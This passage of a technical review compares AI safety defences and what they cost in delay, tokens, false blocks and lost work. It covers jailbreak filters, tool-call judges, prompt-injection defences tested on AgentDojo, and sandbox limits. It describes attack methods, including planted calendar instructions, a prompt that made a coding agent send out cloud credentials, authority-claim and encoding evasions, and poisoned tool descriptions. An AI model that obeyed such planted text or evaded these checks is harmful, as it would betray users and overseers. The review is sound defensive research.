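| Provider's filtering service | 0.05–0.36 s | Kuamr and colleagues |
| Language model trained as a filter | 0.17–3.7 s | Shahin and Alsmadi; Kuamr and colleagues |
| General-purpose LLM judge | 0.4–4.5 s | Kuamr and colleagues |
| General-purpose LLM judge with reasoning | 1.8–8.9 s | Kuamr and colleagues |

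### What defences do to ordinary answers

A defence can make a model less useful even when it doesn't block a request. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured this for 11 jailbreak defences on six small open models. They sort the defences into four families:

- A rule-based check blocks suspicious input. The one they tested uses perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text looks to a language model.
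- Output checks inspect the finished answer. Llama Guard does this with a separate model, while Self-Exam asks the original model to judge its own answer.
- Input reflection and alignment covers six methods that add safety instructions or examples, or have a model consider or rephrase the request first. Self-Defend is the strictest.
- Perturbation and multi-round methods alter the prompt to disrupt an attack. SmoothLLM makes several altered copies, generates an answer to each and takes a vote.

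The researchers tested safety with the unsafe questions in XSTest, which tests whether models can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar. They measured false blocks with XSTest's safe questions and ordinary requests from the Open Assistant collection. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers as compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the researchers checked a sample of 200. Other tests covered school mathematics, following instructions, and multiple-choice questions on health, law and mathematics.

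| Defence | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary requests fully refused | School maths correct | Health questions correct | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1.6% | 80% | 49% | 8.0 s |
| Perplexity filter | 14% | 43.3% | 80% | 49% | 8.9 s |
| Llama Guard | 14% | 3.2% | 80% | 15% | 8.2 s |
| Self-Defend | 0.5% | 36.6% | 50% | 11% | 8.1 s |
| SmoothLLM | 11% | 3.5% | 72% | 48% | 46.7 s |

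The effects also vary between models. PriorityGoal, which instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness, reduced the share of unsafe questions answered from 18% to 7.5% on a DeepSeek model, but raised it from 7.5% to 26% on Llama 3.1. It also reduced Llama's score on school mathematics problems from 81% to 8%. An operator who changes the underlying model therefore needs to test the defence again.

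Much of the delay comes from extra output tokens. On Llama 3.1, SmoothLLM increased the average output from 504 tokens to 3,016, and the time per answer from 12.5 seconds to 75. Llama Guard added about 720 input tokens but no measurable delay, because models read input much faster than they write output. Those tokens still add to the bill if the provider charges for input.

Zhang and colleagues advise on four types of deployment. For busy general-purpose assistants, they recommend simple rules such as the perplexity filter, which preserved accuracy and added little delay. Their results count against this choice, because on all six models the filter refused 43–45% of ordinary requests and never reduced the share of unsafe questions answered by more than 3.5 percentage points. The filter may have preserved accuracy because carefully written exam questions are more predictable to a language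 model than informal messages are. If each lost customer costs $5, as in the earlier chatbot example, these false blocks would cost about $2 per request.

For consumer applications with moderate risk, they suggest output checks such as Llama Guard. Llama Guard refused few ordinary requests but had little effect on safety, with changes ranging from 4 points better to 2 points worse. For high-stakes uses that need maximum safety, they suggest Self-Defend, and warn that it reduces helpfulness. Self-Defend was easily the most effective at blocking, but on the three models with published accuracy figures, scores on health questions fell from 42–53% to 10–14%, close to the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. The hospital in the earlier example is a high-stakes deployment, but a defence like this would probably make its summaries worse.

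The researchers suggest SmoothLLM for settings with determined attackers, if the operator can tolerate the delay. Their study couldn't test this properly because the unsafe questions in XSTest are worded plainly, whereas SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter both target attacks that add strings of strange characters to a prompt.

### Weighing security, delay and false blocks

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested disguised attacks by running nine jailbreak methods against 13 filter set-ups protecting Llama 3 8B. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of one attack, which uses strange characters, from 13% to 2%. Averaged over all nine methods, however, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with SmoothLLM and 24% with no filter. Most of the increase came from an attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages.

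The Security-Efficiency-Utility framework has five measures. Security covers the attack success rate and the share of attacks that pass the filter, efficiency covers added delay and GPU memory, and utility is the false block rate. The two security measures can differ widely. Llama Guard let through 70% of attacks when it screened inputs, but only 23% of all attacks succeeded, because the model itself refused most of those that got through. Without the filter, 24% succeeded. The filter therefore reduced the probability of harm by only one percentage point, which is the figure to use in the expected-loss rule.

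Screening answers instead of prompts cut the share of harmless but toxic-looking prompts that the WildGuard filter wrongly blocked from more than 10% to less than 5%. A likely reason is that the answer shows whether the request was really harmful. Attacks succeeded at similar rates, 14% when the filter screened prompts and 16% when it screened answers, but screening answers added more delay.

Wang and colleagues rank the filters by scaling the five measures from 0 to 1 and averaging them. Prompt Guard, an earlier version of the small filter that Corll tested, comes first because it is fast and needs little memory. GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons before each verdict, comes last when it screens inputs, although it had the lowest attack success rate. The individual scores are more useful than the ranking, which depends on giving every measure equal weight. If an operator ignores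 delay and memory, as might be reasonable for an overnight job, GuardReasoner comes first when it screens outputs, and Prompt Guard drops to seventh.

The chip maker NVIDIA, which sells filters, published its own measurements in *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*. NVIDIA tested a company chatbot on 215 interactions that NVIDIA put together itself.

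| Filters | Average delay of the whole system | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions to the model | 0.91 s | 75% |
| Content filters on input and output | 1.29 s | 83% |
| The same plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 89% |
| The same plus topic control | 1.44 s | 99% |

The first layer added 0.38 seconds, and the other two together added 0.15 seconds. Output speed fell by 13%. NVIDIA gives no false block rate, so the figures don't show whether the last configuration is better overall. The benefit of topic control depends on how many off-topic questions the test contained.

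### Judging an agent's tool calls

The same approach can screen an agent's actions if the filter receives a text description of each one. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) gave filters a task and a proposed tool call, and asked whether the call fitted the task. For example, a call that downloads and runs a program doesn't fit a task to summarise meeting notes. The test had 1,081 samples in Chinese, with English translations. The main results cover 457 malicious calls caused by injected instructions or poisoned documents, and 464 harmless calls.

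| Filter | Malicious calls detected | False block rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI, a small classifier | 8–10% | 0% | 0.20–0.26 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94–96% | 28–29% | 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 38% | 0.6–0.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98–99% | 10–20% | 0.9–1.2 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93–95% | 3–12% | 1.0–1.1 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95–97% | 24–34% | 2.0–2.2 s |
| Cascade: Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 92–93% | 2–7% | 2.8–3.0 s |
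| Cascade: Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 95–96% | 6–10% | 2.7–3.0 s |

BART-MNLI judges whether one statement follows from another, and Ge used it without training it for this task. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how suitably trained small classifiers would perform. The five LLM judges detected similar shares of attacks but differed greatly in false blocks, so false blocks should matter more than detection in choosing between them. GPT-4o-mini's low rate of false blocks may understate its real rate, since it also generated the test samples.

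A separate judge can help even if it uses the same model as the agent. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 15 models that could both carry out tasks on web pages and classify the pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model flagged the injection in a separate detection test.

The cascades' three-second delay is partly due to how they were tested. About half the samples were malicious, so the first judge sent most calls to the second. If only 1% of calls were malicious, it would send on 24–35%, and the median call would need only the first check. Limiting Qwen3.5-9B to ten output tokens reduced its median delay on the Chinese samples from 2.0 to 0.3 seconds, with almost the same detection rate. With that limit and 1% malicious calls, a cascade ending in GPT-4o-mini would take roughly 0.6 seconds on average. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's test of its own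 cascade for prompts, reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 571 milliseconds. Such a gap is expected when only a minority of inputs need the slower check.

Ge also proposes routing calls by risk. Low-risk calls, such as reading files or working inside a sandbox, would go only to BART-MNLI, while an LLM judge would check deletions, external network requests and changes to transactions. Ge did not test this arrangement. If 80% of calls were low-risk and the judge took one second, the average delay would fall to about 0.36 seconds. But BART-MNLI would add 0.2 seconds to each low-risk call and provide very little protection, because it misses at least 90% of attacks. Skipping the check for these calls, which Ge also mentions as an option, would reduce the average to 0.2 seconds. Calls would need to be classified carefully, because reading a file that contains passwords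 is not low-risk.

### From test sets to live traffic

Attacks are much rarer in live traffic than in these test sets, so a smaller share of blocked calls are malicious. Ge calculates that when 1% of a service's calls are malicious, this share is 12–33% for the cascade ending in GPT-4o-mini and only 3–4% for Qwen3.5-9B alone. When one call in 1,000 is malicious, even the cascade's best figure falls below 5%. Operators of live classifiers therefore aim for much lower false block rates than most of these filters achieved. Tests with only a few hundred harmless inputs are too small to confirm such low rates.

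A high score on known attacks doesn't guarantee a high score on new ones. Ge's judges detected 99–100% of 100 attacks from another published benchmark. Ge then wrote 30 attacks to evade them, for example by claiming that someone in authority had approved the action. Detection fell to 50% for GPT-4o-mini and 63% for the two Qwen models tested. Thirty attacks are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a jailbreak method that adapts over several messages succeeded 91% of the time without a filter. With filters, it succeeded 64% of the time in the best case and at least 85% in all the others. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 filters, found that simple encodings such as Base64, which rewrites text as strings of letters and digits, made harmful prompts harder to detect.

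A filter may detect published attacks more easily because its models learned the benchmark's examples during training. *Gate AI* names this contamination as its largest unmeasured risk. Testing with attacks written after the models were trained avoids the problem.

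## Benchmarks of prompt-injection defences for agents

Researchers run agents through whole tasks in a simulated environment to see whether an agent with defences still finishes its work, and whether an attack that gets past a filter does damage. Tests on single prompts or tool calls don't show either of these. Most studies of prompt-injection defences use AgentDojo, a simulated environment from 2024.

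### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools for office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or arranging a lunch, and a set of attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger. Each attack case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and plants an instruction to pursue that goal in something the agent will read during the task, such as an email or the description of a calendar event. The banking suite has 16 user tasks and 9 attackers' goals, which make 144 cases.

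The agent's tool calls change simulated accounts and files, so a program can check whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker asked. Most studies report task success without an attack, task success under attack, and attack success rate.

These figures mean little without results for the same model undefended. Without any defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 58% of ordinary tasks in one study, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% in another. Undefended models also vary in their resistance to attack. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that a standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any defence would look excellent with that model.

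### Filtering tool results

The simplest defence checks whatever a tool returns before the agent reads it. Ma and colleagues ran PIGuard, a small classifier that detects injected instructions, on each sentence of a tool result and deleted the sentences it flagged. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which an agent with PIGuard finished sooner than one without it, partly because the agent had less text to read.

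The filter's main drawback is that it deletes useful information. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a frontier model, PIGuard reduced success on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of more than a third of the agent's successful work. The standard attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases even without the filter, so the risk removed was much smaller than the loss.

A general-purpose language model can filter more selectively. PromptArmor uses one to remove injected instructions from each tool result. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, task success fell from 58% to 54% with PromptArmor and to 35% with PIGuard. PromptArmor's extra model calls made tasks under attack take 83% longer.

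### Re-running a step

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, tests what caused the agent to choose an action. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard takes four steps:

1. It has a language model rewrite the latest tool result so that commands become neutral descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report.
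2. It gives the agent's model the same task and the same past actions, but with the rewritten results, and asks for the next action again.
3. It compares the two proposals. If the same tool appears with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.
4. It blocks any call that fails this comparison and returns an empty result with a warning.

A legitimate call should appear in both runs because it follows from the user's own request, while a call caused by a planted instruction tends to disappear once rewriting neutralises the instruction. The rewriting and the second run of the agent's model at each step roughly triple the time per task.

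The agent still works from the original text because rewriting loses detail. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, task success was 71% with AttriGuard and 62% when the agent had to act on the rewritten text. Milder rewriting, like a looser filter threshold, raised task success to 76% but let 12% of attacks succeed, compared with none at the normal setting.

Legitimate calls can also disappear by chance, especially in long tasks. Some travel tasks take up to 18 tool calls. Llama 3.3 70B was less consistent between the two runs than other models, and its success on travel tasks fell by about 20 percentage points.

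AgentSentry (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison each time a tool returns a result. It looks for passages that try to direct the agent, deletes them from a copy of the result, and checks whether the agent would still propose the same action. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to schedule a lunch, but a calendar entry contains a planted instruction to forward the user's unread email. The agent looks up a contact and creates the event, which it would also do without the planted instruction. It then proposes to read the unread email, which it would not do without the instruction, so AgentSentry blocks that action and the agent finishes the booking from the cleaned text.

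Cleaning the text after an alarm and continuing lets an agent complete many more tasks than stopping does. Under attack, an agent defended by AgentSentry completed 92% of office tasks with cleaning, and 55% when the researchers made AgentSentry end the task at every alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

AgentSentry compares up to four versions of a step but reuses results where it can, so the number of model calls only roughly doubles. With Qwen3-Max, the mean time per task rose from 26.4 to 50.1 seconds under attack, and from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds without one. The increase without an attack is usually more useful for planning, since most real tasks contain no attack. AgentSentry was less reliable in a separate test of longer workflows, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and it intervened in 9 of 96 harmless workflows.

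### Separating planning from untrusted data

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program that calls the necessary tools. A quarantined model extracts values such as names and dates from untrusted text but cannot call tools. Before each call, security policies check where every argument came from. For example, a policy could stop the agent from sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

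No attack succeeded against CaMeL in tests by He and colleagues, but it was by far the slowest defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent using CaMeL produced 28 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent and took 14 times as long. CaMeL's planner must also write its program before seeing any of the data, so the plan may be wrong if the right next step depends on what a document says.

Other designs isolate the planner less strictly. IPIGuard plans the order of tool calls in advance but lets the agent freely use tools that only read data. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the main agent plan one step at a time but keeps raw tool results out of its context. Before each call, the main agent specifies the fields it expects, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool result and returns only those fields. If a worker tries to take an action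 with side effects, another model checks the action against the user's request. If that model rejects it, the system cleans the text and tries again.

Even without these checks and cleaning, the isolation reduced attack success from 31% to 2% with GPT-4o-mini. Cleaning every tool result reduced attack success further but also lowered task success to 51%. Cleaning only after a rejected action let the agent complete 64% of tasks, about the same as without a defence.

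### Rules on tool calls

Progent limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A language model writes a policy based on the user's request and can update it during the task. Writing and updating the policy takes extra model calls. In Wen and colleagues' tests, an agent with Progent used about three times as many tokens as an undefended one. Progent checks each tool call against the policy deterministically, but unlike operating-system restrictions, these checks enforce a policy that a model may have got wrong.

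Planted instructions can also reach an agent through the descriptions of its tools, which it sees at every step. A false description of a harmless backup tool can lead the agent to misuse its email tool, even if it never calls the backup tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences, including Progent, failed to stop many of these attacks. The paper's own defence, Tool-Guard, checks whether each proposed call fits the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or earlier results. If a call fails these checks, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and asks the model to plan from each list separately. The tool remains available, but descriptions on the other list can no longer influence its use. An agent with Tool-Guard uses about 1.5 times as many tokens as one with no defence.

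### Delay, tokens and lost work

He et al. tested the defences below on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every column except task success without an attack comes from runs under one fixed attack. The times cover the whole system, but the token counts cover only the main agent, so they understate the total tokens used by defences that call other models.

| Defence | Time per task | Input tokens | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
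|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 s | 11,900 | 58% | 33% | 33% |
| Repeating the user's request | 14.1 s | 15,000 | 62% | 38% | 30% |
| PIGuard | 6.7 s | 4,100 | 35% | 11% | 2% |
| PromptArmor | 21.1 s | 6,400 | 54% | 50% | 0.7% |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 s | 12,800 | 67% | 53% | 0% |
| IPIGuard | 102.9 s | 43,900 | 74% | 60% | 5% |
| CaMeL | 165.5 s | 126,600 | 38% | 42% | 0% |

PIGuard is fast, but the agent completed only 11% of users' tasks under attack. AttriGuard hardly raises the token count because the undefended agent spends tokens on the attacker's task. Fewer attacks succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B, and with that model AttriGuard doubled the main agent's token use. IPIGuard's task success is high mainly because its advance planning made Gemini stop less often to ask the user for the current time, which has little to do with security.

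Other studies used different models and attacks. Each pair of percentages in the next table shows the result without a defence, followed by the result with it.

| Study and model | Defence | Cost relative to no defence | Task success, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | AgentSentry | 2.2 times the time and 2.5 times the tokens without an attack | 86% → 80% | 33% → 0% |
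| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | AttriGuard | 2.0 times the time under attack | 86% → 76% | 33% → 7% |
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | AGENTSYS | 4.0 times the tokens | 64% → 64% | 31% → 0.8% |
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Progent | 3.2 times the tokens | 64% → 63% | 31% → 7% |
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 7.4 times the tokens | 64% → 30% | 31% → 0% |

The expected-loss rule shows how these costs compare. AgentSentry added 21 seconds to a task without an attack. At $36 an hour, that costs 21 cents if someone is waiting and nothing if nobody is. Task success fell from 83 of 97 tasks to 78. If a completed task is worth $20, the five lost tasks cost an average of $1.03 per attempt, so lost work matters more than delay. (Five tasks is too small a difference to measure precisely.)

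If one task in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and the price of tokens is ignored, AgentSentry would break even if a successful attack cost about $3,700. On the same assumptions, PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro would break even only at $70,000 or more. PIGuard causes nearly seven times as much lost work, and it prevents fewer attacks because DeepSeek-v4-Pro already resists most of them.

### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

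Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary. In He and colleagues' tests, an agent with CaMeL completed 66% as many tasks as an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 62% as many using Llama 3.3 70B. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, which used GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 47%. The choice of model is a likely reason for the difference, because CaMeL requires the model to write a correct program in advance. This is harder than choosing one action at a time, and a small model will probably make more mistakes.

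CaMeL also needs security policies written for each set of tools. Ma and colleagues used the policies from CaMeL's developers on AgentDojo, but did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, because that would have required extensive new policies. In AgentDyn's original evaluation, CaMeL had completed no tasks with any of the models tested. Developers who choose a suitable model and write the policies themselves can therefore expect much better results than those from a comparison that uses CaMeL with a weaker model or unfamiliar tools.

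Like CaMeL, AttriGuard, IPIGuard and Progent have produced inconsistent results. In He and colleagues' tests of their own defence, AttriGuard, almost no fixed attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared it with their own defence, AgentSentry, between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and AttriGuard intervened in 21–26% of harmless tasks. Each team had an interest in its own defence, and they used different models and attacks, so neither set of results is conclusive. IPIGuard raised task success by 16 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash in one study and lowered it by 7 points with GPT-4o in another. Progent lowered task success by at most 7 points on AgentDojo in Ma and colleagues' tests, but on AgentDyn it lowered it from 47% to below 7% with one model and from 37% to below 7% with the other.

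Even AgentDojo scores aren't always comparable. The benchmark has grown from 629 attack cases to 949, and all of the increase came from office tasks, which now make up 59% of cases, up from 38%. Ma and colleagues leave out the office tasks because agents fail so many of them. Papers also define success differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count a task under attack as successful only if the agent also avoids the attacker's goal, while He and colleagues count any completed user task. Defences can therefore be compared within a study but not ranked across papers.

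The attack success rates in the tables also come from fixed attacks. As with filters that screen text, attacks tuned to a particular defence succeed more often. Ma and colleagues found this for most defences that had stopped the fixed attack, and He and colleagues found it for AttriGuard and every other defence they tested this way. Filters generally lost more of their protection than defences that restrict actions or track where data came from.

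### What reviews find about cost

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences from papers available by October 2025. Of these, 33 require computation beyond the agent's own, and 18 of the 33 rely heavily on another language model. Ten need a person, for example to write a policy or authorise a data transfer. None protects against attacks that aim to exhaust the system, such as by trapping an agent in an endless loop, which could also increase the operator's bill.

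The review also includes tests of eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. Task Shield, which uses a language model to check each action against the user's goal, took 3.1 times as long as no defence. Progent took 21% less time than no defence, but only because it refused many tasks early, and task success fell below 30%. Time per completed task would be a fairer measure than time per attempt.

In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues covered 274 papers and likewise found that stronger protection consistently adds delay and uses more tokens. They also note that attack benchmarks lack measures that are comparable across studies, other than attack success rate. Buyers can therefore look up how often a defence stops attacks more easily than how much delay and token use it would add to their own tasks.

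### Tasks that leave more to the agent

Attack success also depends on how much a request leaves unspecified. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks by how much the agent had to take from outside content. The table shows how often the fixed attack succeeded against undefended agents.

| What the request leaves open | Example | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
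| Nothing | Change my address to the one given here | 43% | 36% |
| Details of the action | Pay the bill in this file | 64% | 55% |
| The action itself | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | 88% | 83% |

The last row comes from only four user tasks, so its percentages are imprecise. The same ordering appeared in two of AgentDyn's three suites but not in the suite of everyday errands, possibly because the agent there read similar amounts of untrusted content whatever the user had asked.

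When a user tells an agent to follow a document, it is hard for any defence to separate legitimate instructions from planted ones. In testing AttriGuard, He and colleagues exclude requests that leave the decision entirely to such a document, which they treat as outside the defence's scope. Of the 41 defences that Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 can't handle tasks in which the next action should depend on what the agent reads, such as following the set-up instructions in a software project.

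Progent and DRIFT, another defence that restricts an agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. However, on many requests that name no action, they allow only tools that read data, so the agent can open the to-do list but can't carry out the items on it.

These results suggest that an agent's autonomy should depend on the request as well as on the agent's permissions. An operator could let an agent act alone when the user has named the action and the recipient, and require approval when both come from a document. Asking users to be more specific also reduces the risk without extra computing, though it takes some of their time.

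Requests that leave only details open are still risky, because planted text may contain a false fact instead of an instruction. An invoice with the wrong account number, for example, contains no suspicious command for the agent to detect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested attacks designed around AgentSentry's mechanism, and the only two that succeeded used false facts. In Wang, Li and colleagues' tests, even the stronger defences did little to stop attacks that altered a value the agent had to look up. For payments, a fixed rule that compares the account number with a trusted record would catch the error without having to recognise an attack.

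## Experiments that restrict what an agent can reach

CaMeL and Progent check an agent's tool calls. A sandbox instead uses the operating system to limit every program the agent runs. A command that needs a forbidden file, server or privilege fails, regardless of why the agent ran it.

### Why the limits hold

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine instructions but told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking unapproved connections would have stopped the upload, and limiting which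 files the agent could read would have kept it from getting the credentials.

The operating system checks each connection or file access as it happens, which takes very little time compared with a model call, so the delay t in the expected-loss rule is close to zero. The drawback is that when a legitimate task needs something the limits forbid, the agent fails or uses time and tokens looking for another way. In small tests reported in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), a restrictive sandbox prevented all observed harm from attacks, but legitimate work succeeded in only 6 of 8 cases in one set and 12 of 24 in another.

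### How Boundary-Bench works

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this price on a larger scale. Their tool, Boundary-Bench, adds security policies to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software or repairing a code repository. They tested 12 pairs of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build and the rest in Terminus-2. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, which makes 9,612 runs:

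- **Control:** the agent has administrator ("root") privileges, an open network connection and write access everywhere.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, with no other new restrictions.
- **NIST-derived high:** the agent is also unable to contact servers outside a list of 205 approved domains, write outside its working folders and a few others, or regain privileges through another program.

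The researchers matched these restrictions to controls in NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue, but don't claim compliance with it. Linux enforces the policy, and any program the agent starts inherits the restrictions. The agents weren't told about the rules and encountered them only as ordinary errors, such as a refused web request or a read-only file system. Before each run, automatic probes confirmed that the restrictions worked.

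Two measures describe the effect of a policy on each pair:

- change in success = success rate under the policy − success rate in control
- change in cost = 100 × (cost under the policy − cost in control) ÷ cost in control

The first is in percentage points. The second is relative to the pair's own cost, because one pass through all 89 tasks cost $13 with the cheapest pair and $316 with the most expensive.

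### What the strictest policy cost

Every pair lost success and became more expensive. The last column leaves out seven tasks that the policy made impossible.

| Model | Success, control → strictest | Change in points | Cost of one pass | Change in cost | Change in points, 82 possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | −7.1 | $46 → $123 | +167% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | −9.7 | $46 → $59 | +29% | −3.2 |
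| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% → 67.8% | −11.2 | $316 → $375 | +19% | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% → 63.3% | −11.6 | $123 → $164 | +33% | −4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% → 65.2% | −12.3 | $215 → $290 | +35% | −6.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% → 44.2% | −15.4 | $19 → $26 | +36% | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% → 63.3% | −15.7 | $25 → $30 | +23% | −9.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% → 40.4% | −16.5 | $20 → $27 | +34% | −11.8 |
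| Kimi K3 | 72.3% → 54.7% | −17.6 | $25 → $37 | +47% | −12.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% → 55.8% | −17.6 | $30 → $39 | +31% | −13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | −18.0 | $13 → $15 | +16% | −12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | −18.3 | $114 → $138 | +21% | −13.5 |

Removing administrator privileges caused most of the drop in success. Average success was 74% in the control condition, 61% under the non-root policy and 59% under the strictest policy. This is probably because agents usually install software for the whole system, which an ordinary user can't do even without further limits on files.

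### Impossible tasks and faulty graders

To find out which tasks were still possible, Davidovich and colleagues replayed each task's official solution under the strictest policy. The official solution still worked for 50 tasks, and they wrote a different, compliant solution for another 32. The remaining seven have no compliant solution. Six require the agent to write to a protected location, for example to install a program in a system folder, and one requires a file from a website not on the approved list.

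These seven tasks account for 60% of Grok 4.5's extra cost under the strictest policy. Grok spent about $48 on them under that policy, compared with $1.28 in control. On the other 82 tasks, its cost rose by 68%, still a larger increase than any other pair's. An operator could avoid much of this waste by capping spending on each task.

Five of the benchmark's graders were also faulty, because they checked for the result only in places that the policy protects, though the task did not require it to be there. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite. None passed the original grader under the strictest policy, but 81% passed a repaired one that also checked the agent's own folder. A second repair raised success on another task from 0% to 19%, and the other three repairs made no difference. The figures in the table come from the original graders, so they overstate the average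 loss by about one point. Correcting for both the impossible tasks and the faulty graders reduces the average loss from 14 points to 7.4.

Repairing a grader doesn't help if the agent leaves its work where other sessions can't use it. In one task, agents installed a statistics package and got the right estimates in 34 of 36 runs. But they installed it where only their own script could find it, so every run failed when the grader opened a new session.

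### How the runs failed

Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. On the 82 possible tasks, 2.4% of runs stopped early in the control condition and 2.7% did under the strictest policy. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. The pairs using Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while almost all the extra failures in pairs using Codex were wrong solutions. Wrong solutions are harder to notice than timeouts because catching them takes a test or a reviewer.

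Davidovich and colleagues also ran two tasks 100 times with and without the strictest policy, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The success rate stayed at about 84% under the policy on a task that involved building a compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% on one that involved training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

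Whether a task's official solution still worked under the restrictions also predicted how much success and costs changed. On the 50 tasks where it still worked, success hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%) and costs rose by an average of 14%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and costs rose to 2.6 times the original. An organisation could therefore replay its existing build and installation scripts under a proposed policy before paying for any agent runs. The scripts that fail show which work the policy will make harder.

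### Choosing the model and the restrictions together

A benchmark run without restrictions can be a poor guide to which model to use under restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 cost almost the same in the control condition, but under the strictest policy Grok cost twice as much as Sol for nearly the same success. Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 were within 1.5 points of each other in the control condition, but Opus 4.8 led the other two by about 8 points under the strictest policy.

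The choice of model also affects whether the restrictions are worthwhile. If a completed task is worth $20, the strictest policy costs $2.09 per task with GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.93 with Claude Sonnet 5, counting lost work and extra model use. If one task in 1,000 would otherwise cause harm and the policy prevents all of it, the policy breaks even when the average loss per harmful task is about $2,100 with Sol and $3,900 with Sonnet 5.

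The results also depended on the harness. Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in Grok Build and 13.9 in Codex. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate in the control condition was 71.9% in Codex but 34.5% in Grok Build. Grok 4.5 was much more expensive than Luna in both harnesses, so the cost difference seems to come mainly from the model.

Small differences between pairs may be due to chance, since each task had only three trials and the changes have no confidence intervals. MiniMax M3's cost rose by 81% under the non-root policy but only 36% under the strictest one, which suggests that the cost figures are noisy. All the tasks come from one benchmark, and many assume administrator privileges. The strictest policy also adds several restrictions at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of network limits. Operators could probably prevent some failed attempts by telling the agent which domains and folders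 it may use, so the measured effects may be larger than necessary.

### What the limits prevent

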